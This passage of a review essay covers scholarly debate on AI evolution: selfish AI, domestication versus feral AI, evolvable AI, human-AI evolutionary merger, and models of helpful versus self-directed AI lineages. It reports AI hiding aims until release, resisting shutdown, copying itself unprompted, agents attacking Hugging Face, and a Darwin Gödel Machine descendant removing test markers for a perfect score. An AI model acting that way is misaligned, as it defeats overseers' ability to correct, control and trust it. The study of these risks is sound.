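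Hendrycks's definition of selfishness blurs this difference. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AI that they understand less well. Hendrycks also counts many systems that take over people's jobs as selfish. Competition plainly spreads AI that replaces workers, so the premise is plausible in this broad sense. But the premise then supports a conclusion like that of Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually lose influence, rather than the prediction that AI will deceive its owners and resist shutdown.

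### How Darwinian a process can be

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They rely on Godfrey-Smith's view that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions are features that vary by degree.

One dimension is the accuracy of copying, which has to be high but not perfect, as Yudkowsky's encrypted machines illustrate. Most computer viruses, for example, multiply at different rates but never mutate. Another dimension is how smoothly success changes as traits change. A population can improve step by step if small changes have small effects, but it easily gets stuck if most small changes are disastrous. Two more are whether individuals succeed because of their own traits or through luck, and whether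 they have specialised reproductive cells, such as eggs and sperm. Human societies are a marginal case because they can grow at each other's expense without clearly reproducing.

Boudry and Friederich think AI differs from the typical biological case in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a new system may descend from many earlier ones. Engineers also make large changes and sometimes start again from scratch. These are good reasons to expect AI to evolve differently from animals, but not to expect it to be safer. Bacteria also acquire genes from unrelated bacteria, which helps antibiotic resistance spread.

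Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers direct variation when they predict what a change will do, and they direct selection when they decide which systems to keep. Directing selection has the larger effect, because even a breeder with only random variants can choose what counts as success. An animal that fights off its rivals may leave more offspring in the wild, but on a farm it breeds only if the farmer lets it, and the farmer may prefer a calmer animal. Lewontin's conditions hold in both places, but on the farm the traits that help an animal survive by itself no longer decide which animals breed.

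Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions halfway through his argument. They say he uses a broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, to show that AI will undergo it, but then predicts the results from what blind selection has done in the wild.

### AI as a domesticated species

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Dogs that attack people often die young or never breed, and many breeds have become docile as a result. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems resemble domesticated animals, since developers decide which systems to train, release and withdraw. OpenAI's GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with small changes and competing against other models. Domestication does not guarantee safety,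 however, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

Hendrycks had anticipated this reply in an appendix, where he argues that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is of little use here because competition limits what developers can choose. In his view, a developer who makes AI more competitive is carrying out natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. After terrorists bombed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the cost of legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over several decades, under strict regulation.

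These examples show that competition does not have to make products more dangerous. But airlines have an unusually strong reason to be careful, because crashes kill their own customers and are widely reported. An AI system could harm people who never bought it, and do so too slowly for anyone to blame the seller.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list every way it might fail, and engineers understand its inner workings much less well than those of a reactor. But breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years, and some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. Their ignorance did not make selection blind, because they still decided which plants to keep.

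Unlike a potato, though, an AI system may be able to recognise a test. If it already had aims of its own, it could work out what its developers wanted and hide its own aims until after its release. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce selfishness, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish in each of many generations without their developers selecting against the change. This is a sound answer to Hendrycks's claim about selection, but it offers little reassurance about AI. Boudry and Friederich say that if deceptive AI caused a catastrophe, it would be a small consolation that natural selection was not to blame.

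Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money, they would go feral, as domestic animals do when they escape and breed freely. They illustrate this with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots in a walled park fight for control of a factory and the winners build more robots. They agree with Hendrycks that such selection would favour AI that preserves itself and resists shutdown, and that this would be a grave danger.

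They add that a highly intelligent AI might plan its own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would make the process less Darwinian, but humans would still have lost the control over reproduction that defines domestication.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 three researchers warned in the journal *PNAS* that evolution could make AI dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. They were Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels, a Belgian AI researcher, and Szathmáry, the theorist of major transitions. They focus on evolvable AI, meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, according to their abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*.

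They distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control copying, as in Boudry and Friederich's account of domestication. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves and compete without human control, which is the same as going feral.

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several breeder methods that developers already use. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt use repeated variation and selection to improve the instructions people give a language model. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, and these programs rediscovered some of the central ideas of machine learning.

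Researchers have also created small, confined ecosystems. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes a simulation called Tierra in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and so did parasites that lived off other parasites.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model produce a changed version, and tests the result. Boudry objects that humans chose the tests, which are fixing software bugs and solving coding exercises. He is right that this is still breeding, but the humans are selecting for skill at writing and changing programs, which an AI system would also need to copy itself and survive without them.

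Evolvable AI could also change by recombining parts that already work. Rana and Singh (2026) note in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the *PNAS* paper treats several kinds of ready-made component as genetic material, including fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further for a particular purpose, and adapters, which are small add-ons that change how a model behaves. Developers can also merge several models into one. Just 20 optional add-ons allow more than a million combinations. Recombination weakens Yudkowsky's objection that market selection supplies too little information to design anything complex, because engineers have already designed the parts and selection would only have to find combinations that spread.

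### Whether breeders can keep control of AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are not reassured by the comparison with domestic animals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders have selected animals for traits that don't affect human control over their reproduction. Higher milk yield, for example, doesn't help a cow escape. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is the main reason humans can control other animals. The NESS (2026), a science blog, adds that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

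Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control, which shows that skill at a task does not automatically bring a desire to escape. But chess programs can only choose moves, and nobody selects them for their ability to write software or use the internet.

Control over AI is also more dispersed than control over a herd. When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and change them. The company may have selected for obedience, but a social media platform may then select for the ability to hold people's attention, and criminals may select for the ability to break into computers. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan. He thinks breeders with different aims are less likely to produce the same selfish type everywhere.

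Müller and his co-authors ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger effect. Boudry considers this framing misleading, because one could equally say that poodles' genes manipulate humans by making the dogs fluffy. He compares AI that holds people's attention to cigarettes, whose harm comes from companies' pursuit of profit rather than from blind evolution. His account of the cause is fair, but for human dominance it matters more whether people can stop the harm, and decades of campaigning have not ended smoking.

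Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He agrees that attempts to eliminate them would favour the variants best at evading those attempts, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not the end of the world, and he points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while feral AI needs people to run power stations and make chips.

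### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry had made his case to general readers in May, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). *PNAS* later published a shorter version as a letter. He argued that AI remains domesticated and that the three researchers had overstated how close it is to a dangerous form of evolution.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that even breeding can go wrong, because people who breed complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 systems have a dangerous tendency, and 90 of those 100 show it in tests. If developers discard the 90, the tendency falls from 10% of systems to about 1%. But the tests can't detect the 10 dangerous systems that remain, so repeating the tests will not help. Even without plotting anything, a system may behave differently in situations that the tests did not include.

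The three researchers also cited tests in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit instructions. They grant that evolution did not produce this ability, but they think the ability makes an ecosystem scenario possible. For selection to begin, the copies would also have to differ from one another, pass on their differences and survive outside the laboratory.

In his rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers will probably see only outward behaviour, but says that the same was true of every breeder until recently. He also denies that language models deceive people in the biological sense. A moth does not know that its misleading wing markings deceive predators, but the genes for those markings become more common if predators leave it alone. According to Boudry, a language model's spread does not depend in this way on whether it deceives its users.

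That is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that AI companies retrain deceptive models and select against them. If companies remove the deceptive models they catch, a model's spread depends partly on whether they catch it. The effect may be weak, and people still control the process, but it gives undetected deception an advantage over detected deception.

The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and say people should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that refusing a technology can be dangerous too. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led countries to burn more fossil fuel, and the air pollution killed tens of thousands of people. He accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk might justify an exception, and he supports a ban on releasing AI that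 copies itself. They still disagree mostly about how close the danger is. One reader told Boudry that the boundary had already collapsed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July. But an escape leads to evolution only if the systems leave modified descendants.

### Heredity among real models

Researchers can measure how AI models inherit traits. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Developers who fine-tune a model can record which one they started from, so the researchers could reconstruct family trees. One family, which began with an IBM model, had 147 members over five generations. Some lines ran to nearly 40 generations.

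The researchers used the labels that describe each model, such as its licence, languages and task, in place of DNA. Models in the same family resembled each other much more than models picked at random. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, were more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each child kept 90% of its parent's traits and changed the rest at random, two siblings would share only about 81% of their traits. The siblings must therefore have changed in similar ways.

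The changes also had clear directions. Licences changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases of inheritance. The researchers could rank the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went down the list, generally from restrictive terms to looser ones. Models also tended to lose languages other than English, and a child model's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

These results support Hendrycks on variation and inheritance. AI models form lineages, some far longer than the ten generations that Yudkowsky allowed for corporations. But Hendrycks's precise conditions for selection require that offspring retain variation without a systematic bias, and the traits of models on Hugging Face show such a bias. He presents these conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so selection could still act on the models alongside the developers' strong influence, though it might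 be weaker than that influence.

Boudry and Friederich can point to the same results as evidence that people direct the variation. Yet the study also shows that an original developer may keep little control. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include Google's terms. But developers who gave the descendants a different licence most often chose one without those restrictions. This fits Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's description of many independent selectors, although here the selectors are human.

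The study can't show whether selfish AI spreads. It relies on models' labels rather than their behaviour, and siblings may look alike partly because the same software filled in their records. The data cover only published models with a recorded parent, and leading companies keep many of their best models private. Comparing parents with children also measures only the transmission term of the Price equation. To measure selection, researchers would have to test whether models with a given trait, such as a tendency to flatter users, attract more downloads and leave more descendants than similar models without it.

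### Testing whether an AI system could become a lineage

Rana and Singh think regulators will struggle to apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. Assessors would check whether the system can start new copies of itself, whether it can change its own instructions, memory or code, and whether those changes last and pass to later versions. They would also look for pressures that make some variants spread more than others, and for access to outside resources such as cloud computing.

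Almost every commercial product faces selection in the market, and many AI agents can already save memories or rewrite code. So in practice, the main difference between ordinary products and systems that could go feral would be the ability to make copies and obtain computing power.

Rana and Singh would ban AI systems from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision. Developers of high-impact systems would have to test in advance that they could shut a system down in unfamiliar conditions. They would also keep records of each system's lineage, including changes to its memory and tools, and digitally sign each variant so that they could revoke it later.

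Most of these are prohibitions and duties, and the proposal gives no figure for how much copying or variation is too much. The shrinking documentation on Hugging Face suggests many developers would keep poor records unless someone required better ones. Revoking a signature would stop a copy only if the companies that rent out computers refused to run unsigned agents.

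## From 2023: whether humans and AI could evolve as one unit

Both sides in the dispute over breeding and escape treat humans and AI as separate lineages. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) argued that they could instead come to reproduce together, so that natural selection would act on them as a unit. Neither would then leave descendants without the other, and competition between them would largely end.

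### How two microbes became one cell

Biologists speak of a major transition when formerly independent units come to reproduce as one. The complex cells of animals, plants and fungi arose this way from two microbes, a bacterium and an archaeon, which is a single-celled organism from a separate branch of life. The two probably began as loose associates that may have exploited each other. At some point the archaeon engulfed the bacterium, or the bacterium invaded it. When the host divided, its daughter cells received bacteria too, so a bacterium that killed its host could no longer be passed on. The original bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply cells with usable energy.

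A composite like this counts as a new evolutionary individual only if Lewontin's conditions hold for the whole. Composites must differ from one another and produce new composites that resemble them, and the differences must affect how many they produce. Partners that merely help each other do not qualify. A bumblebee and a clover plant may both benefit from their partnership, but the bee's offspring do not inherit the clover that fed their mother.

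When the partners are unrelated, heredity is the hardest condition to meet. Each partner can already reproduce, but something has to keep their descendants together.

### Conditions supplied from outside

Natural selection among composites cannot explain how composites first came to reproduce, because it can't begin until they do. Rainey thinks their surroundings can make them reproduce at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding. He imagines a pond where bacteria can reach enough oxygen only by growing in mats around reeds. The reeds stand too far apart for the mats to merge. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another mat settle on the empty reed. The mats now have offspring, although no cell has any adaptation for living in a group. Cells that grow slowly but make more glue may build longer-lasting mats, which leave more offspring.

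Two of Rainey's colleagues demonstrated the principle with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They put equal numbers of both strains into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used each survivor to start two new ones, with about 100 cells each. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both strains persisted, because selection among communities had overcome the competition inside them.

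However, the experimenters did all the copying and choosing, so this was a kind of breeding. In mathematical models that Rainey cites, the partners eventually evolve interactions that keep the mixture steady without outside help, but the experiment did not reach that stage.

### Passing an AI from parent to child

Rainey argues that law or custom could do for humans and AI what the experimenters did for the bacteria. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. The AI on a personal device can also vary, because it learns from its user, but it doesn't reproduce. It would if a rule required parents to copy the contents of their device to a new one for each child. Parents already do something similar when they give a child an old phone with their apps and information on it. If the AI also influenced its users' health or choice of partner, some pairs of person and AI would leave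 more descendants than others.

At first, the AI would depend completely on people, but people could manage without it. Rainey expects selection to make people dependent on the AI too, until the pairs stayed together without the rule. Butler's mechanical limbs would then be heritable, which they had not been before.

He considers humans much less likely to merge with one another, as bees have done in a hive. Human societies do not leave offspring societies that resemble them, and individuals can gain by breaking rules that put them at a disadvantage. Leaving reproduction to one member of each group would solve this, but he calls the prospect "truly horrific". In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Andersson and Czárán propose that a human transition already took place more than half a million years ago, when closed groups with their own cultures became higher-level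 units.

One objection is that hammers also affect survival, and parents can hand them down. Rainey answers that AI can learn from its user and respond at once, which a hammer can hardly do. That could make dependence grow faster, but it doesn't make inheritance more reliable, because an AI that keeps learning may soon differ from the one the parent passed on.

Selection on families would also be slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in ten weeks, but 35 human generations of 28 years would take 980 years. A government would have to enforce the rule for much of that time, while companies kept updating the AI. If each year's updates replaced 10% of what a child's AI had inherited, only about 5% would remain after 28 years. Rainey worries that governments, or political and religious groups, could alter the information for their own goals. If they made the same changes to every child's device,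 they would erase the differences between families that selection has to act on.

### AI that spreads between strangers

Rainey also considers whether people and the microbes that live in them could evolve as a unit. He says they would if babies received these microbes only from their mothers at birth and none moved between people afterwards. AI is far from meeting that condition, because a company can send the same assistant to millions of strangers in a day.

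Like the habits in Boyd and Richerson's models, AI that spreads between strangers can therefore do well even if its users have fewer children. Suppose most adults leave one child each on average. Users of a helpful AI assistant leave 1.1, and users of a harmful but more engaging one leave 0.8. All the children adopt their parents' assistant. Each user of the helpful assistant also passes it to an average of 0.1 other people's children, and each user of the harmful one to 0.5. While both assistants are rare, their users multiply in each generation by

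helpful: 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2

harmful: 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3

After ten generations, the number of harmful assistants has more than doubled relative to the number of helpful ones. If children could get an assistant only from their parents, the factors would be 1.1 for the helpful assistant and 0.8 for the harmful one, and over the same period the number of helpful assistants would grow 24-fold relative to the number of harmful ones.

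Rainey's rule requires parents to pass their AI on to their children, but it would align the interests of humans and AI only if it also stopped most other copying of the AI. That would mean giving up much of what makes software cheap and useful.

Even strict inheritance can leave some conflict. Rainey suggests that children should receive AI from only one parent, because mitochondria from two parents would compete inside the child. But in most plants, mitochondria pass to the next generation through seeds and not pollen, and in many species some carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen. This removes one of the plant's two ways to reproduce but doesn't affect how the mitochondria are passed on.

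### Altering selection or being inherited

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg considered AI that is not passed down through families. Their opening passage, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in a blog post of the same title, describes an imagined AI system spread through the world's institutions, "nonreplicating, yet unified in function". It would learn from people, advise them and probably modify its own code. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans could provide reproduction and energy while the AI served as the centre for information.

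A single worldwide system of this kind could not meet the conditions for an evolutionary individual. It would have no offspring and no other systems to differ from, and the covariance in the Price equation is zero in a population of one. Competition might determine which of several AI systems lasted longest, but outlasting the others would not count as reproduction.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* acknowledges this limit by separating AI that only alters selection on humans from AI that people inherit. A dating service, for example, may change which genes become common by affecting who has children with whom, but the children do not inherit the service as part of themselves. Rainey places today's large language models in the first group because companies retrain and update them, and they do not reproduce independently. So no current system meets the heredity condition.

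AI that copied itself, as in the ecosystem scenario, could also form partnerships with people. It would start with its own interests, so the partnership would need a way to punish or exclude cheats. In an abstract reproduced by The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further and suggest that evolvable AI could itself change what the units of evolution are.

Rainey's most plausible example is a business. Companies copy themselves poorly, as Yudkowsky objected, but AI could change that. If an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, its owners could copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff around it. The new company would resemble the old one and could take months to set up rather than a human generation. Competition would then favour the combinations of AI and staff that copied themselves most reliably. Staff would be recruited rather than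 born into the company, and Rainey expects companies to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

He gives no example of a company that already reproduces in this way. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), his paper sets out how researchers could recognise a merger but does not predict one.

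### Depending on AI without merging with it

People may become hard to separate from their AI even if the two don't reproduce together. Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, describe a person who can either investigate the world directly or ask a chatbot, which takes less effort but is less reliable. As the chatbot learns about the person, its guesses become more convincing. The person also gets worse at finding things out directly, and so asks the chatbot more often. They simulated such a pair and measured how well it carries information from its past into its future. From this they conclude that the pair can form a single individual.

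The simulation is very simple. The user's knowledge is either good or poor, the chatbot's model is either strong or weak, and the researchers chose how strongly each affected the other. The simulation shows that a pair can count as one unit by this measure, but it does not show that any real user has merged with a chatbot. The measure also does not require offspring. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call the relationship parasitic if the AI gains information while the person loses the ability to cope alone, but this loss may not reduce the number of children the person has.

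Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that thinking as a unit and evolving as a unit can each occur without the other. To think as one, a person and an AI would have to maintain a shared memory of events, in which the person's recollections changed the AI's records and the records changed what the person later remembered or inferred. The person would also have to be able to correct mistakes. Shi describes this degree of integration as "not established". Dependence on a tool is not enough, so a navigation system is still an external aid even to someone who would be lost without it.

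Dependence on AI may affect human dominance sooner than evolution does, because people can hand over decisions within a few years. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) warn that a human and an AI could become so tightly coupled that the human no longer corrects the AI and the pair amplifies its own errors. This could happen to someone who is isolated or too attached to a chatbot that keeps encouraging them, even if they are highly intelligent.

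### What happens to the parts

The parts of a merged individual usually lose their independence. Genes in a chromosome no longer copy themselves separately, and most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants after it dies. A human mitochondrion has only 37 genes left and cannot live outside a cell, while the nucleus, which arose from the archaeon, controls most of what the cell does. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion even though they created AI, because selection on the merged individual does not depend on which part came first. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) likewise reports that humans might become subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates.

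Hochberg is less troubled. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account, he calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" and notes that past losses of autonomy produced more complex and stable forms of life. But that describes the combined organism, and people have reason to care about what happens to its parts. Mitochondria, like cattle, are numerous but not dominant, and many human cells contain hundreds or thousands of them.

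A part that is essential now may later become dispensable. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, descends from ancestors with mitochondria but has lost them completely. It had acquired bacterial genes that could do an essential job previously done by the mitochondria. Similarly, a company built around AI could get rid of its staff once machines could replace them. A partnership that reproduced through human children would better protect the human lineage, but it would not give those children control.

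The merged pairs would also keep competing with each other and with people who stayed out. Staying out need not mean extinction, since bacteria still outweigh all animals many times over. But bacteria can live in many places where animals cannot, whereas people without AI would want the same land and jobs as people with it.

Unlike the ancient microbes, humans can see a merger coming and set its terms. Under Rainey's scheme, they could repeal the inheritance rule while the partnership still depended on it. Once people could no longer manage without inherited AI, repeal would change little, because parents would pass the AI on anyway.

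## From 2023: mathematical models of humans and evolving AI

Most arguments about how AI will evolve depend on quantities that nobody has specified, such as how strongly people favour the systems that help them. The economist Tyler Cowen made this complaint about Hendrycks's case that natural selection favours AI over humans. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he pointed out that biology and economics are full of formal models. He asked why Hendrycks, whom he reported as putting the chance of doom above 80%, had reached such an extreme conclusion without one.

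Cowen wanted a model in which people copy and recommend AI that pleases them, so AI should evolve to please people, at least for a while. He also wanted the model to include people's ability to tie an AI's rewards to its results, as employers do with staff. In standard economic theory, this works best with workers who don't mind risk, because they can bear all the gains and losses from their own effort. Workers who dislike risk need some protection from it, which gives them less reason to work hard. Cowen added that people would stop investing in AI that did no useful work, which is a kind of selection.

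### Programs that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a breeder scenario with something like Cowen's first feature. Humans set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants receive, but the programs design those descendants.

The model departs from a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The theorem follows from the Price equation if the trait z is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so if offspring exactly resemble their parents,

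change in mean fitness = variance of fitness ÷ mean fitness

A variance is never negative, so mean fitness can't fall. If half of a population has a fitness of 1 and the other half 3, the mean is 2, the variance is 1, and the mean in the next generation is 2.5.

Mutation removes this guarantee because it brings back the transmission term. A very fit type whose mutants mostly fail can lose to a less fit type whose mutants do almost as well as it does, as experiments with viruses have confirmed. Genetic mutations are usually small and roughly reversible, so a population can still settle into a stable mixture. A program, however, may design a successor that has little in common with it, so Harris represents the possible programs as a tree that branches forever and never returns to an earlier design.

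Mean fitness can keep falling on such a tree. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, selection has no better program to favour. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply in each generation. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have 1.1, while another has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have 1.2. The second program's descendants outnumber the first's from the 14th generation onwards and eventually take over.

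Harris proves that fitness reaches its maximum under a condition he calls η-locking, which requires at least a fixed fraction η of every program's offspring to be locked copies. These copies have the same fitness as their parent and only ever copy themselves, so they preserve what a lineage has already achieved if a redesign goes badly. If fitness also has an upper limit, nearly all programs end up close to the highest fitness that any line of designs can approach.

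A weaker condition, that each program has a chance η of producing something at least as fit as itself, guarantees only that the long-run average fitness is at least η times the maximum, or a tenth of it when η is 0.1. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking may not be enough, because a new program can be so much fitter than its predecessors that its offspring greatly outnumber them, even though many of those offspring are useless.

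### When deception adds to fitness

Maximum fitness benefits people only if the fittest programs are also useful. Harris shows that if average usefulness changes smoothly with fitness and stays within limits, it settles at the value corresponding to maximum fitness. The result fails if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, because a tiny remaining share of unfit programs would be enough to cause one.

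He then supposes that people reward programs for capability but also, unintentionally, for deceiving them. If a program can earn up to 10 points for capability and up to 5 for deception, the winners will score 15 and be as deceptive as possible. The proof works only if the two contributions add together, programs inherit them independently, and locking holds. As in the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics, the outcome depends on whether deception, on balance, leads to more or fewer copies of an AI system.

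Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated tests, which would remove the reward for fooling human judges, but he accepts that programs might still exploit the tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which changes its own code, has already produced an example that a human judge might have noticed. According to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), one of the machine's descendants got a perfect score by removing the markers that a test used to detect false claims of tool use.

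The programs in Harris's model don't communicate, respond to what people do, or merge their code, although developers already merge real AI models. Harris's model therefore can't show how people's treatment of AI and AI's treatment of people might affect each other.

### Why helping everyone is not enough

In the main paper, Lo and Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that interaction to test Butler's claim that dependence would make machines kind.

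The mathematical models divide AI into instances, each with enough computing power to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that inherit the same behavior, for example from the same training recipe, form a lineage. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from about three months to a year. A human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, so it spans about 25 to 120 AI generations.

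Lo and Zhao call an instance's behaviour self-directed when the instance spends everything it earns on creating more instances, and aligned when it gives up part of this growth to provide a service to humans, such as public health. Both terms describe behaviour, not motives.

Suppose one lineage's help makes people richer, and they build more data centres. Every lineage can use the data centres, including those that helped nobody. If helping reduces an instance's growth by a tenth, the helpers shrink by a tenth relative to their rivals in each generation, however much people gain. After 25 AI generations, the ratio of helpers to rivals has fallen to 7% of its starting value. Help that benefits all lineages equally therefore can't spread by selection, even if every lineage would die out without humans.

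A helpful lineage needs an advantage that its rivals don't get, and people could supply one after a failure. Instances of the same lineage share software and infrastructure, so a fault, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown can stop them all at once. If people restore helpful instances first, being helpful improves a lineage's chance of recovering.

For example, suppose that a failure occurs once in 50 generations and that people restore every helpful instance and no others. A lineage that never helps disappears at the first failure, while one that always helps survives intact but grows 10% less in each of the other 49 generations. If only a fifth of a lineage's instances help, it loses four-fifths of them in the failure but grows only 2% less in each normal generation. After 50 generations, it is about 13 times as large as the lineage that always helps.

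Growth compounds, so one disaster can wipe out the gains of many good generations. Selection therefore favours lineages that behave as if they disliked risk, even if no AI system has any attitude to risk. This is relevant to Cowen's question of whether AI would be risk-neutral.

### How much help selection favours

If people offer no rewards in normal times, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when the share of its instances that help humans is

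f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

If the formula gives a number below 0, the share is 0, and if it gives a number above 1, the share is 1.

Here p is the probability of a shared failure in one AI generation, and c is the fraction of its normal growth that an instance gives up by helping. After a failure, people restore a helpful instance with probability s, the targeting accuracy, and a self-directed instance with probability 1 − s. An accuracy of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The difference between the two probabilities is r = 2s − 1.

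The last two symbols measure recovery. Human restoration capacity, hH, is the number of instances that each restored instance carries into the next generation because of human help. The lineage's capacity for self-repair, hA, is the number that every instance carries over without human help.

The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance, which rises as failures become more frequent and as helping takes fewer resources. The next term subtracts for self-directed instances that people restore by mistake. The last term subtracts for self-repair, which protects a lineage even if it doesn't help.

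The first term is easy to derive if targeting is perfect and there is no self-repair. Let m be the number of instances that a self-directed instance produces in a normal generation. The lineage's average logarithmic growth is then

p log(f hH) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf))

This is highest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = p/c.

The table gives the favoured share when a failure has a 2% chance in each generation and helping costs a tenth of normal growth.

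| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair as a share of human capacity | Share of instances that help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | about 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | about 0.016 |
| about 0.855 or lower | 0 | 0 |

With an accuracy of 0.9, r is 0.8 and mistaken restoration lowers the original 0.20 by 0.98 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.12. Self-repair at 5% of human capacity lowers it by another 0.06. At that accuracy, helpful behaviour disappears once self-repair reaches about 6% of human capacity. Even with perfect targeting, it disappears at about 20%.

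The formula also assumes that instances act independently, so a lineage can contain both kinds of behaviour. If all instances behave the same way in each generation, the lineage can't spread its risk. Always helping then beats never helping only if targeting accuracy is above about 99.4%, compared with 85.5% for independent instances. Real systems probably fall between these two cases. Lo and Zhao note that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

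Rewards in normal times make helpful behaviour much easier to sustain. Let B be the reward as a fraction of normal growth. Selection favours helping all the time if r × B is at least c. In the example with 90% accuracy, a reward of 12.5% is enough. Cowen was right that people's choices belong in the model and could change its conclusion. But he wrote about AI that pleases people, whereas the model's result depends on people rewarding AI that actually benefits them. A flattering assistant that gives bad advice may please its users, but rewarding it would still be a targeting error.

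### Whether the favoured share is enough for human survival

A lineage may help people a little and still do them more harm than good. In the model, human population growth has an ordinary rate, to which helpful AI adds and from which self-directed AI subtracts. Both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If they can increase without limit, and AI can outgrow the human population without human help, people survive in the long run only if

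share that helps > harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

where benefit and harm are the effects of equal amounts of helpful and self-directed activity.

If benefit and harm are equal, at least 50% of all instances have to help, but only 20% do in the table's best case. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the required share falls to 10%. Targeting accuracy of 90% is still too low, because it gives a share of only 8%. Selection would then preserve some helpful behaviour while the human population declined towards zero. Preventing this would take an accuracy of about 91.5%.

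Butler's argument is stronger when AI can't repair itself at all. As people die out, fewer are left to restore AI after failures, so the AI population collapses and the human population can recover. In this version of the model, AI can't drive the human population to zero, even if it mostly behaves badly.

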